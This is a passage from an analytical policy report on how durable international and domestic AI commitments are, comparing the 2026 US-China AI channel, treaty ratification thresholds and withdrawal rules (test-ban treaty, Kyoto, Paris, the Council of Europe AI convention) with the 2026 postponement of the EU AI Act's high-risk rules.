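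The military agreement, as Bessent describes it, is broader than an earlier promise and less well documented. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. A rule for every military decision that uses AI would also cover logistics, surveillance and air defence. Neither military seems likely to accept such a rule literally, which may be why nobody has written it down.

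### Whether the November exchange took place

In its statement, China promised a November dialogue specifically on AI, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), but there is little sign of one. The Korea Times had read the November date as a reference to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. The leaders did discuss AI there, which fulfilled the September promise if it meant only that the two sides would talk about AI again.

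On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokesperson Mao Ning referred the reporter to the department in charge, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻. EconoTimes found that the governments had still not announced a separate date as of 17 November. Neither government has since published a date, a list of participants or an outcome. The dedicated session therefore appears not to have taken place by the end of November, and neither government faced consequences for missing the date.

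### Miami and the end of the truce

Trump will host the G20 summit of large economies at his golf club near Miami in mid-December. The US and Chinese governments have disclosed little more about the meeting than that Trump and Xi plan to see each other there. China's list of results from Washington, in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), records only that each leader "intends" to attend the other's summit. Neither government has announced an AI agreement for Miami.

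The Miami meeting matters more because it is the last one the two leaders have planned before the truce expires. A two-month extension moved the expiry from 10 November to about 10 January 2027. The leaders agreed in Shenzhen to maintain the truce, but that promise is weaker than a published new date. If the truce lapses, American tariffs could rise again and China could restore its controls on rare earths, the metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Both economies would suffer, so this deadline has consequences that the November date for AI talks lacked.

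The same officials handle trade and AI, and China places the AI talks under the trade mechanism, so a collapse of the trade truce would probably interrupt the AI dialogue too. China has suspended talks over an unrelated dispute before. In August 2022, it cancelled several military dialogues and suspended climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. Military contacts did not fully resume until after Biden and Xi met in November 2023.

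The link could also help. Negotiators near a deadline look for things to add to a package, and an AI commitment is easier to offer than a tariff cut. In January, that could give the channel the staff and definitions it lacks, or produce another sentence about guardrails. The second seems more likely, because one sentence is enough for leaders to have something to announce.

Each short extension of the truce lets either side bring back old complaints. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that the two-month extension pushed tariffs, Chinese purchases, rare earths and technology restrictions into the next round. Bessent was already complaining that China had fallen behind on a promise to buy $17 billion of farm goods other than soybeans. China can likewise bring back its complaint about American limits on chip exports, which Washington tightened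 just before Shenzhen. The AI channel has no expiry date of its own, but in practice reopening the truce reopens it too.

### Treaty, executive agreement, leaders' statement

The United States can make an international promise in four main ways, which differ in whose approval the president needs.

| Form | Who must approve | Example | How the United States gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Presidents have given notice without asking the Senate, as with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2001 |
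| Agreement approved by Congress | A majority of both houses | WTO agreements, US-Korea trade agreement | Presidents claim the right to give notice alone, and the courts have not settled the point |
| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | The president | US-Soviet hotline, 1963 | Any later president can end it under its terms |
| Leaders' statement | Nobody | US-China AI channel, 2026 | A government stops acting on it |

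The first three in the table bind the country under international law, but a leaders' statement doesn't. Within the United States, the order of the table matters less than it appears to, because a president can leave even a treaty without the Senate's consent. But a large group of senators from both parties will have voted for a treaty, and a later president would have to explain to some of them why the country was leaving.

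If 100 senators have random limits, like the parties in the CCW calculation, the strictest text that 67 of them would accept has an average strictness of 34/101, or about 0.34. For a majority of 51, the average is 50/101, or about 0.50. A treaty that needed 67 votes would thus have to be about a third weaker than a law that needed only a majority of the Senate.

There is some evidence that treaties are worth the extra effort. The legal scholar Julian Nyarko compared thousands of US agreements from 1982 to 2012 and reported in 2019 that treaties lasted longer than executive agreements. But presidents may have chosen the treaty form for deals they already expected to last, so the form itself may not explain the difference.

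Lighter agreements sometimes last when both sides find them useful. American and Soviet officials signed the hotline agreement in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the two governments kept the link through the Cold War and after it. It cost little, and neither side gained by cutting it. An AI incident line could last for the same reasons if governments staff it.

A leaders' statement from Xi's previous state visit to Washington, in September 2015, fared worse. Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies. The security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that Chinese intrusions had fallen sharply, but the fall had begun a year before the agreement. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. By then the US had a new president and a trade war had begun.

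Domestic opponents can weaken an international commitment by warning that a later government may abandon it. In March 2015, while Obama was negotiating limits on Iran's nuclear programme, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke such a deal "with the stroke of a pen". Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018. The United States also joined the Paris Agreement without a Senate vote, and has since left, rejoined and left again.

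### The Congress that sits from January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take over on 3 January, a week before the truce is due to expire. They cannot formally reopen the AI channel, since Congress never approved it, but they can change the conditions around it.

Some AI legislation would make an American commitment firmer. According to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, the United States has no formal AI legislation, and the government reviews new models before release through a nominally voluntary arrangement. A promise to China about testing therefore depends on American companies continuing to cooperate. If Congress made the review compulsory, a president could promise more, and a successor would need a new law to end the requirement. Transformer's "What the blue tsunami means for AI policy" (November 2026) judged that strong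 AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

Other actions by Congress could make the package easier to reopen. The proposed MATCH Act would extend export controls on chip-making equipment and press allies to follow. Beijing sees it as a possible trigger for escalation, according to Sinolytics' *What the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing delivered for business*. Congress can also refuse to fund cooperation. Since 2011 it has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China without special clearance, and for a time it applied the same ban to the White House science office. A similar provision in a spending bill could end the AI dialogue without a vote on AI safety itself.

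Courts are another domestic risk. The Supreme Court struck down a core part of Trump's tariffs, and their restoration had to be addressed at the May summit, according to China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit*.

Rush Doshi, a China specialist quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Taiwan*, thinks Xi wants to lock in a favourable truce that will outlast Trump's presidency. Nothing the two leaders have agreed so far would do that. On balance, the new Congress makes a durable American commitment more feasible, but it also makes the current arrangement slightly less safe, because a fight over chips could start in its first weeks and a law on AI would take months to pass.

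Congress could most easily strengthen the channel through the annual defence bill, which lawmakers rarely allow to fail. They overrode Trump's veto of it in January 2021. A short provision could name the office that answers the line, fund it and require a yearly report on its use. That would keep the American end open after Trump leaves office in January 2029. China could still decline to answer, as its defence minister did in February 2023 when his American counterpart called after US forces had shot down a Chinese balloon.

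## From signature to binding force

If the United States and China had signed a treaty on AI in 2026, their signatures alone would not have put it into effect. Before a treaty enters into force, a signatory's only duty under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is not to do anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A government can end even that duty by announcing that it will not join. The United States did so in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

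This makes the gap between signature and entry into force the easiest time to reopen a treaty. A government that has changed its mind can leave the text unratified, with no notice period. A longer gap also leaves time for more elections. A government whose ratification the others still need can ask for something in return, which those that ratified early can no longer do.

The ratification threshold largely determines how long a signed treaty takes to enter into force. Suppose a treaty needs ratification by 44 named states, and each has a 95% chance of ever ratifying, independently of the others. The chance that all of them ratify is 0.95^44, or about 10%. If each has a 99% chance, it is still only 64%. If ratification by any 44 states were enough, a few refusals would not keep the treaty from entering into force.

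### The test-ban treaty and its 44 named states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which prohibits all nuclear explosions, has a threshold of this kind. It enters into force 180 days after all 44 listed states have ratified it. The list contains the states that had nuclear power or research reactors during the negotiations. Britain, China and Russia did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test, so they insisted that the list include all three.

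India refused to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. It also objected to the rule that certain states, including India, had to ratify the treaty before it could take effect. India called the rule unprecedented and contrary to customary international law, according to *History of the Treaty* by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). In August 1996 India blocked consensus in the Geneva forum where governments had negotiated the text. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. Moving to a body that could vote got the treaty adopted, but it still needed India's ratification to take effect.

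Thirty years after the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature, 188 states have signed it and 179 have ratified it, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026). It still lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it needs to enter into force. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but did not ratify, and the US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, citing the American failure to ratify.

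Because the treaty was not in force, Russia needed only to pass a domestic law. If it had been in force, Russia would have had to give six months' notice and explain which extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk.

The threshold also gives the holdouts little reason to ratify first. One state's ratification would not bring the ban into force unless the other eight also ratified, so each can hold back its own as a bargaining chip. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American think tank, has published the view that China would probably ratify if the United States did. The treaty would still need ratification by India, Pakistan and North Korea.

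Much of the treaty works anyway. Its organisation in Vienna has more than 300 staff. Its monitoring network is 90% complete and detected all six North Korean tests. Only North Korea has tested a nuclear weapon this century. The treaty may deserve only part of the credit for other states' restraint, since the United States, Russia, Britain and France had all stopped testing before governments adopted it.

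The informal ban on nuclear testing looks less secure now. Lederer's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that in late 2025 both the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing, and that President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which they deny. The treaty provides for on-site inspections to settle such accusations, but no state can request one until the treaty is in force. The United States had not resumed testing by late September 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Funding problems also threaten the treaty's monitoring, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

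### Kyoto and the price of the last ratification

According to the United Nations treaty record, the Kyoto Protocol needed 55 ratifications to enter into force, including those of enough industrialised countries to account for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. No particular country had to ratify, but the emissions condition gave large emitters something close to a veto.

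In 2001 President George W. Bush withdrew American support for the Kyoto Protocol. The United States had produced 36% of the relevant emissions, and Australia, which also stayed out, had produced 2%. The remaining countries accounted for about 62%, and the treaty needed 55% to enter into force. Russia had about 17% and Japan 8.5%, so either could now block it alone by not ratifying.

Japan and Russia both used the opportunity. At talks in Bonn and Marrakesh later that year, the other governments agreed to let them count more of the carbon that their forests absorb. Russia's allowance almost doubled, from 17.6 to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year. The 1997 text had left the forest rules open, so some of this still had to be negotiated, but the other governments also found it hard to refuse the two countries because they needed them to ratify.

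Japan ratified in 2002. The countries that had ratified by then accounted for 43.9% of the emissions, according to *Political History of the Kyoto Protocol* (2003), and only Russia could bring the total above 55%. Russia took more than two years longer to ratify than Japan. In May 2004 the EU made a deal supporting Russian membership of the WTO, and President Putin announced the same day that Russia would speed up its ratification. Russia ratified that November, and the protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005, more than seven years after governments adopted it.

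Russia probably never meant to refuse ratification. Its emissions had collapsed along with Soviet industry, so it stood to gain from selling spare quotas, and Michael Grubb, a climate economist, argues that it had reasons to stall but none to reject the protocol. A state in that position can benefit from delay whether or not it intends to ratify. If negotiators had set the emissions condition higher, at 65%, the United States alone could have kept Kyoto out of force for good.

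### Paris, in force four days before an election

The Paris Agreement also required 55 parties and 55% of emissions, but negotiators measured the second condition against global greenhouse gas emissions. This small change removed the vetoes. China had 20% of the total and the United States 18%, so even together they could not have stopped the agreement from entering into force. Blocking it would have taken a group with more than 45%, such as China, the United States and Russia.

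Governments also hurried. Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, had promised in May 2016 to cancel the agreement. His opponents abroad wanted it in force before he could take office, which meant meeting the threshold by 21 December, thirty days before the inauguration. The United States and China joined together in early September. The EU normally waits until all its members have ratified, but that autumn its ministers let the Union join alongside the few members that were ready. The parties met the threshold on 5 October, and the agreement took effect on 4 November 2016, four days before the election and less than eleven months after its adoption.

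Better arithmetic only partly explains this speed. Joining also committed countries to little, because the targets were not legally binding. President Obama could therefore join without asking the Senate, which would almost certainly have refused.

| Treaty | Condition for entry into force | Time from adoption to force | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban treaty | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years | Any one of the 44 |
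| Kyoto Protocol | 55 parties, with 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide | 7 years and 2 months | Russia or Japan, once the United States and Australia had refused |
| Paris Agreement | 55 parties, with 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions | Under 11 months | At least three of the largest emitters together |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Five signatories, at least three of them member states | Not in force after two and a half years | No single state |

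A threshold based on shares could also work for a treaty on computing power. According to the UN panel, the United States has roughly 75% of the capacity of the largest AI supercomputers and China 15%. Under a 55% threshold, the treaty could bind American companies while China stayed outside, which Washington would not accept. A threshold between 85% and 90% would require both countries to ratify, and no other government could hold the treaty up, because the two have 90% between them. Negotiators would have to fix the shares as of a given date, as Kyoto did with 1990, since a few large data centres could otherwise change who had a veto while parliaments were still debating.

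The Vienna Convention also keeps a treaty in force if its membership later falls below the threshold, unless the treaty provides otherwise. The Paris Agreement stayed in force for its other parties when the United States left. The test ban treaty was not yet in force when Russia revoked its ratification, so the revocation moved it further from taking effect.

### The two American exits

The Paris Agreement made leaving slow. A party could give notice only after three years of membership, and its withdrawal took effect a year after that. Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it could not give notice until 4 November 2019. It did so that day, and the exit took effect a year later, the day after Trump lost the 2020 election. Joe Biden applied to rejoin on his first day as president, and the United States became a party again on 19 February 2021, after 107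 days outside.

The second exit needed only one year. Even if the three-year wait restarted when the country rejoined, it ended in February 2024, so Trump's government could give notice as soon as he returned to office. The UN received the notice on 27 January 2025 and set the exit for 27 January 2026, according to its formal notification to the other parties, *United States of America* (2025).

How much the three-year wait protects an agreement depends on when a country joins. The United States joined in 2016 at the end of a presidency, so nearly all of the wait fell in the term of a successor hostile to the agreement. When it joined again in 2021, at the start of Biden's presidency, the wait ended while he was still in office and had no wish to leave. A permanent two-year notice period would have protected the agreement better the second time, though fewer governments might have accepted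 it.

In 2017, Trump could have left the Paris Agreement faster by leaving its parent treaty, the 1992 UN climate convention, because a country that leaves the convention also leaves Paris. The convention's three-year wait had expired in the 1990s, so one year's notice would have ended American membership of both. His first government did not use this exit, but his second has given notice under the convention too. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) gives the effective date as 27 February 2027. A later president would have to rejoin the convention before rejoining Paris, and American lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's 1992 approval would still be enough.

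### What a slow exit achieves

The United States stopped carrying out the Paris Agreement long before either exit took effect. In June 2017 Trump announced that the country would drop its emissions target and stop paying into the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries. During the second notice year, his government cancelled billions of dollars in clean-energy awards and halted work on major offshore wind projects, according to ESG Today's *U.S. Formally Exits the Paris Agreement (Again)* (2026). It also made trade threats over the shipping framework that year. The notice period prevented none of this because the agreement left targets and spending to each government.

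The delay did keep the first departure short enough to reverse. It also kept American diplomats in the negotiations, where they helped write the agreement's detailed rules in 2018, and no other country followed the United States out. These benefits of continued membership would matter less in a treaty that limited what a country could build, because a government that stopped complying would gain an immediate advantage over the others.

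For such a treaty, the notice period instead gives the remaining parties time to respond. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends four months, because the fastest data centre construction so far took about that long. Finke considers a state outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to train a model at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre for them. The signatories would need enough warning to stay ahead of that state.

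That number depends on the remaining parties knowing what the departing state is doing. If that state could expel inspectors on the day it gave notice, the others would spend those four months guessing. A treaty could require inspections to continue until the last day, but a departing government is the most likely to ignore this rule. Suspending chip sales or other benefits as soon as inspectors lost access would probably be a stronger safeguard than a longer notice period.

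### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The AI convention has by far the lowest ratification threshold of the four treaties in the table, but it is still not in force. It needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states.

The EU's participation has made those three ratifications harder to get. Of the Council of Europe's 46 members, 27 belong to the EU, and none of them has signed separately because the EU joined for the Union as a whole. Of the other 19, fifteen have signed, from the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Norway to Andorra and San Marino, according to the Council of Europe convention's treaty record. The other five signatories are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay, and only one of these could count toward the four ratifications still needed. The convention can enter into force on 1 April 2027 at the earliest, and that date moves a month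 later for every month the missing ratifications are delayed.

A low threshold also has a weakness, because Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino could bring the convention into force next year even though no company in any of them trains frontier models. No signatory can extract concessions by withholding ratification, as Russia did over Kyoto, but none has much reason to hurry either.

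The convention would then require little of frontier developers, because it exempts defence, national security and research on unreleased systems. Despite the research exemption, the Council of Europe text requires parties to share relevant information, "as appropriate", on AI's effects on human rights, including risks that have arisen in research. A government that learned of a dangerous capability in a laboratory might therefore have to tell the other parties, although it could plausibly cite the words "as appropriate" or the security exemption to avoid doing so.

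The convention also forbids reservations, which are declarations that exempt a state from particular articles. The only exception lets federal states limit what they promise on behalf of their regions. But parties have wide discretion over how they apply the convention to companies. The proposed decision on the EU's ratification, published by EU Monitor, provides for implementation "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law. When EU lawmakers agreed to delay parts of that Act in the same month as the ratification, they also delayed part of the convention's effect in Europe, without having to consult any other signatory.

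Leaving the AI convention would be easier than leaving the Paris Agreement. The convention has no waiting period, so a party could ratify one day and give notice the next. If a president gave notice on 20 January, the withdrawal would take effect on 1 May. That would give other parties the few months' warning Finke wanted, but it could not keep a country in until the next election, as the Paris rule did when it delayed the first American exit.

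### Applying a treaty before it is in force

Governments can agree to apply a treaty, or part of it, provisionally before it enters into force. The Vienna Convention allows this if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. Provisional application is legally binding, but unless the states have agreed otherwise, any of them can stop by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party.

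Some provisional arrangements have lasted for decades. The 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade never formally entered into force. Governments applied it provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995, partly because provisional application let them keep existing laws that conflicted with the agreement's rules.

Provisional application can also bind a government more tightly than it expected. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors, in 1994 but never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators ruled that Russia had applied the treaty provisionally, and ordered it to pay more than $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Dutch courts eventually upheld the awards. The case gives governments reason to list exactly which articles they will apply provisionally.

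Domestic law also limits provisional application, because many constitutions do not let a government take on obligations that change national law until parliament has approved them. Provisional application therefore suits duties that officials can carry out under powers they already have. It can also be limited by missing institutions. Even if several governments agreed to observe the test ban provisionally, inspections would need an executive council, which does not exist until the treaty is in force.

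The AI convention has no provisional application clause, but the Council of Europe has worked around a stalled ratification before. In 2004 its members adopted a reform of the European Court of Human Rights that all of them had to ratify, and by the end of 2006 only Russia had not. In 2009 the other governments let willing states apply the main changes immediately, including a rule that a single judge could reject hopeless cases. Russia ratified in early 2010.

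Willing signatories could do the same with the AI convention's duty to share information, which would need little or no new legislation. Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU already have officials who evaluate AI models and could start exchanging results. The US president could probably agree to such an exchange alone, and a later president could end it just as easily.

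## Reopening a law before it applies: the EU AI Act

The EU did the reverse of provisional application with its AI Act. The law had been in force for almost two years when legislators postponed its largest set of duties, six days before they were due to apply.

Those duties apply to "high-risk" AI, which covers software for sensitive uses such as sorting job applicants, grading students or policing. It also covers AI safety components in regulated products such as lifts or medical devices. Developers must reduce the risks, check their training data and make sure that people can oversee the system.

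### A deal before the elections

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before most people had heard of general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for the developers of such models to its negotiating position. Parliament then had to agree on a text with the Council before its last session in April 2024, ahead of the European elections in June. Without a deal by then, a newly elected Parliament would have taken over the negotiations, and the EU would have had no AI law in the meantime.

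France, Germany and Italy put the deal at risk in November 2023. In a joint paper they proposed that developers of general-purpose models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha were young companies that hoped to compete with the American laboratories. Negotiators met on 6 December, talked for about 22 hours, took a break, and reached agreement shortly before midnight on 8 December. They gave all general-purpose models light duties on documentation and copyright, and kept the heavier duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

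Governments still had to approve the text. An EU law of this kind needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the population. Four governments can block it if they represent more than 35%. France, Germany and Italy together represent about 47%, so they needed only one ally. Germany's governing coalition argued about the Act until the last days of January 2024, and France held out almost as long. On 2 February the ambassadors of all 27 countries approved it. A blocking vote would probably have meant no Act until well after the elections, and none of the three seems to have wanted that.

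### Fixed dates and late standards

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and set a calendar date for each group of rules. Its first bans applied from February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models from August 2025. The rules for high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk AI in products a year later.

The dates for the high-risk rules depended on technical standards that other bodies had to write. The Act states its requirements in general terms, so companies rely on these standards to know which tests to run and what to document. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply. In May 2023, before legislators had agreed on the Act, the Commission asked Europe's two main standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025),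 they missed that date and then an extended deadline of August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest.

The standards bodies faced no consequences for missing their deadlines, which were only targets, but the Act's deadlines would bind companies whether or not the standards existed. Many governments were also slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules and the bodies that would certify products.

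In July 2025 the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause and no grace period, but on 19 November the Commission proposed a delay.

### What the Commission proposed

The Commission wanted to replace the fixed dates for the high-risk AI rules with dates that depended on when standards or other guidance were ready. Once it had declared them ready, the rules would have applied six months later for high-risk uses and twelve months later for products. Without a declaration, they would have applied on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

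Parliament and the Council both rejected the floating dates and adopted the two final dates as fixed ones. This gave companies certainty but removed the chance of an earlier start. Linklaters' *Omnibus Agreement* (2026) notes that the Commission has no power to move the new dates. If the standards are late again, legislators will have to amend the Act a second time. When the first standard came out, about fourteen months remained to publish the others before December 2027.

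Besides the new dates, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) listed eight groups of changes, from lighter paperwork for mid-sized companies to new powers for the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees general-purpose models. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical and left no alternatives worth comparing. That is hard to accept for the dates, since the Commission could have compared a shorter delay, a longer one, or a delay without the other changes.

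### The failed session and the agreement

The Council, which represents member governments, settled its position on 13 March 2026, and Parliament adopted its own on 26 March by 569 votes to 45. Both supported the delay and the same new dates, but they disagreed about products. Under the original Act, the maker of an AI-controlled machine had to meet the requirements of both the AI Act and the EU's machinery law. Parliament, with Germany's support, wanted the product laws alone to govern some or all of these cases, while the Council as a whole was willing to discuss only technical adjustments.

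On 28 April negotiators talked for twelve hours without reaching a deal. Conventus Law (2026), the fullest account of that session, attributes the breakdown to the dispute over products. Table.Media's *AI omnibus* (2026) reports that the details of a proposed ban on "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people, were also in dispute. Both sides wanted the delay and had already agreed on the new dates, but they were negotiating on the principle that nothing is agreed until everything is, so the delay was not settled either.

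The negotiators met again the following week under the Cypriot presidency, whose term ended on 30 June. They reached a deal at 4:39 a.m. on 7 May, after nine hours of talks. It took machinery out of the AI Act's direct reach but kept the other eleven groups of product laws on the Act's list, including those on toys and medical devices. By August 2027 the Commission must decide where those eleven already protect people well enough for it to relax the AI Act's requirements. William Fry's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) points out that legislators left the issue that had blocked a deal in April to rules that do not exist yet, much as the parties at Dayton sent Brčko to arbitration.

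Formal adoption used up almost all the remaining time. Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Pisonero Hernández's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council followed on 29 June, according to its *Voting result* (2026). The vote took place at a meeting of employment and health ministers, since any group of ministers can pass a law that their ambassadors have already cleared. The two institutions' presidents signed the law on 8 July, and the EU published it on 24 July.

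EU laws normally enter into force twenty days after publication, which would have been 13 August, too late for 2 August. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) shortened the wait to three days "as a matter of urgency", so the amendment took effect on 27 July. The process after the deal took 81 days, and the deal came 87 days before 2 August. The negotiators' practical deadline was therefore some time in May or early June.

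### Why the old dates pushed both sides to settle

Without a deal in 2026, the original Act would have applied on its original dates. Parliament and the Council had both voted to avoid that, so both were under pressure to agree. In 2023, failure to agree would have meant no law, which suited governments that disliked the Act. The 2026 fallback suited the Act's supporters instead, but they were too few to hold out for it.

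The harm the fallback would have done is less clear. Some countries had no authority ready to enforce the rules, so companies might have faced few checks at first. But fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and companies that waited for the standards would have had little time to comply by other means.

The Commission made the fallback worse by proposing to change it. Conventus Law warned after the April failure that companies that had relaxed their preparations since November were now exposed and had to restart at once. The more companies expected a delay, the fewer would be ready in August, and the harder it became for legislators to refuse one. The uncertainty also hurt companies that had prepared on time. After the April session, the Dutch member of Parliament Kim van Sparrentak complained that European companies which "did their homework" now faced "regulatory chaos"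 (quoted in Rajan, 2026, *EU lawmakers fail to reach deal on easing AI rules*).

The pressure may also explain why Parliament accepted an exemption that covered only machinery. Its majority wanted to ease the burden on business, so it could not credibly threaten to let the strict rules take effect in August unless toys and medical devices were exempted too. The Council could not easily make that threat either, and it conceded the machinery exemption.

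### What changed and what stayed

| Subject | Act as adopted in 2024 | After the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education and policing | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | AI Act and machinery law together | Machinery law, to which the Commission must add AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
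| Machine-readable marking ("watermarking") of AI-generated content | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market by August; no delay for newer ones |
| "Nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
| Supervision | AI Office oversees systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model | AI Office has sole charge of most of these and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines |
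| Duties on general-purpose models | From 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The last row matters most for frontier AI. Disagreement over the duties on general-purpose models nearly stopped the Act from passing in 2023, but legislators left those duties unchanged in 2026 when they rewrote the less contested high-risk rules. The business leaders who asked for a pause in 2025 had wanted it to cover both sets of rules.

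The duties on general-purpose models may have escaped postponement because they already applied. Developers had started to comply, and many had signed a code of practice that showed them how, so missing standards were less of an excuse for delay. Postponing rules that companies already follow also looks more like repealing them. But the duties affected few companies, and the Commission, which enforces them itself, had not proposed to weaken them. Either fact could also explain the outcome, and a single case is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

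It also complicates the idea that haste made the Act fragile. Bracy, in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*, cites a colleague at IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, who wondered what the Act would have looked like if legislators had taken a little more time. Yet the rules that legislators settled most hurriedly have lasted. The schedule was the weak point. In 2022 governments asked for 36 months before the high-risk rules applied, but the final text allowed 24 for most of those rules. The longer period would have ended in August 2027, only four months before the new date.

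### How a delay let in new content

Once the Commission had opened the text, others could add to it. After users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, created sexualised images of real people, legislators added a ban on nudification apps that was in neither the original Act nor the Commission's proposal. Parliament treated the ban as a condition of any deal. The ban also covers general image generators if such images are a foreseeable result and the developer has not taken reasonable precautions.

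Other additions loosened the law. The machinery exemption followed intense lobbying by the industry, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU Digital Omnibus Deal* (2026). Legislators also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as high-risk.

Legislators also dropped some of the Commission's proposals. Companies can decide that a system on the high-risk list is exempt because it does only a narrow task. The Commission wanted to stop requiring them to register such systems in a public database, but legislators kept the requirement in a simpler form (Sidley, *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations*, 2026).

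The EU had recently postponed deadlines in one law without waiting to agree on other changes. In February 2025 the Commission proposed a short law to postpone some sustainability reporting duties for companies, and another to rewrite the content of those duties. Parliament and the Council passed the postponement within seven weeks and argued about the content for much longer. A separate law on the AI Act's dates could have removed the August deadline months earlier, but supporters of the machinery exemption, the new ban and any other changes would then have lost their leverage.

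### The case for the delay and the case against it

The Commission mainly argued that, without standards, each company would have had to guess what the Act required, pay for its own interpretation and perhaps start again once the standards appeared. It estimated that the whole package would save between €297 million and €433 million, less than one euro per EU resident.

Industry groups supported the delay and wanted more. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include large American technology companies, called it the "bare minimum", according to Bracy. DigitalEurope, another trade association, regretted that medical devices had not received the same exemption as machinery. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had described the Act as a straitjacket for industrial AI. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who considers the high-risk rules excessive, argues in *A Frozen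 Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU only gained time and left the underlying burden in place.

The Greens and the Left in Parliament saw no need to reopen the Act and said the EU had "yielded to blackmail", although they welcomed the new ban. More than 40 organisations told Parliament in an April letter that the changes would weaken protection against biometric identification and against AI in schools and medicine, according to The Next Web's *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (2026). The European consumer organisation BEUC objected above all to the machinery exemption and to the Commission's new power to relax requirements for other products. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, had warned that moving AI rules into product laws could amount to deregulation.

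The missing standards are a good reason to move the dates, but they do not justify exempting machinery. Changing the Act's content could even have delayed the standards further. Casovan's *AI Act Omnibus* reports that Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the committee that writes them, hoped in April that legislators would leave the Act's structure alone, because structural changes would invalidate some of the committee's work. The Commission could also have written its own "common specifications", which the Act allows when standards are late, though these would have taken time too.

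The delay will also last longer than sixteen months for some products. The high-risk rules do not cover a system already on the market when they start to apply, unless its developer later changes the design significantly. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 can therefore stay outside the rules indefinitely, while a rival launched in January 2028 must comply. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030. The original Act already included this exemption, but the later date extends it to systems launched during the extra sixteen months. Companies now have a reason to launch before December 2027 and to avoid major redesigns afterwards, including redesigns that would make a system safer.

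### How far the comparison with treaties goes

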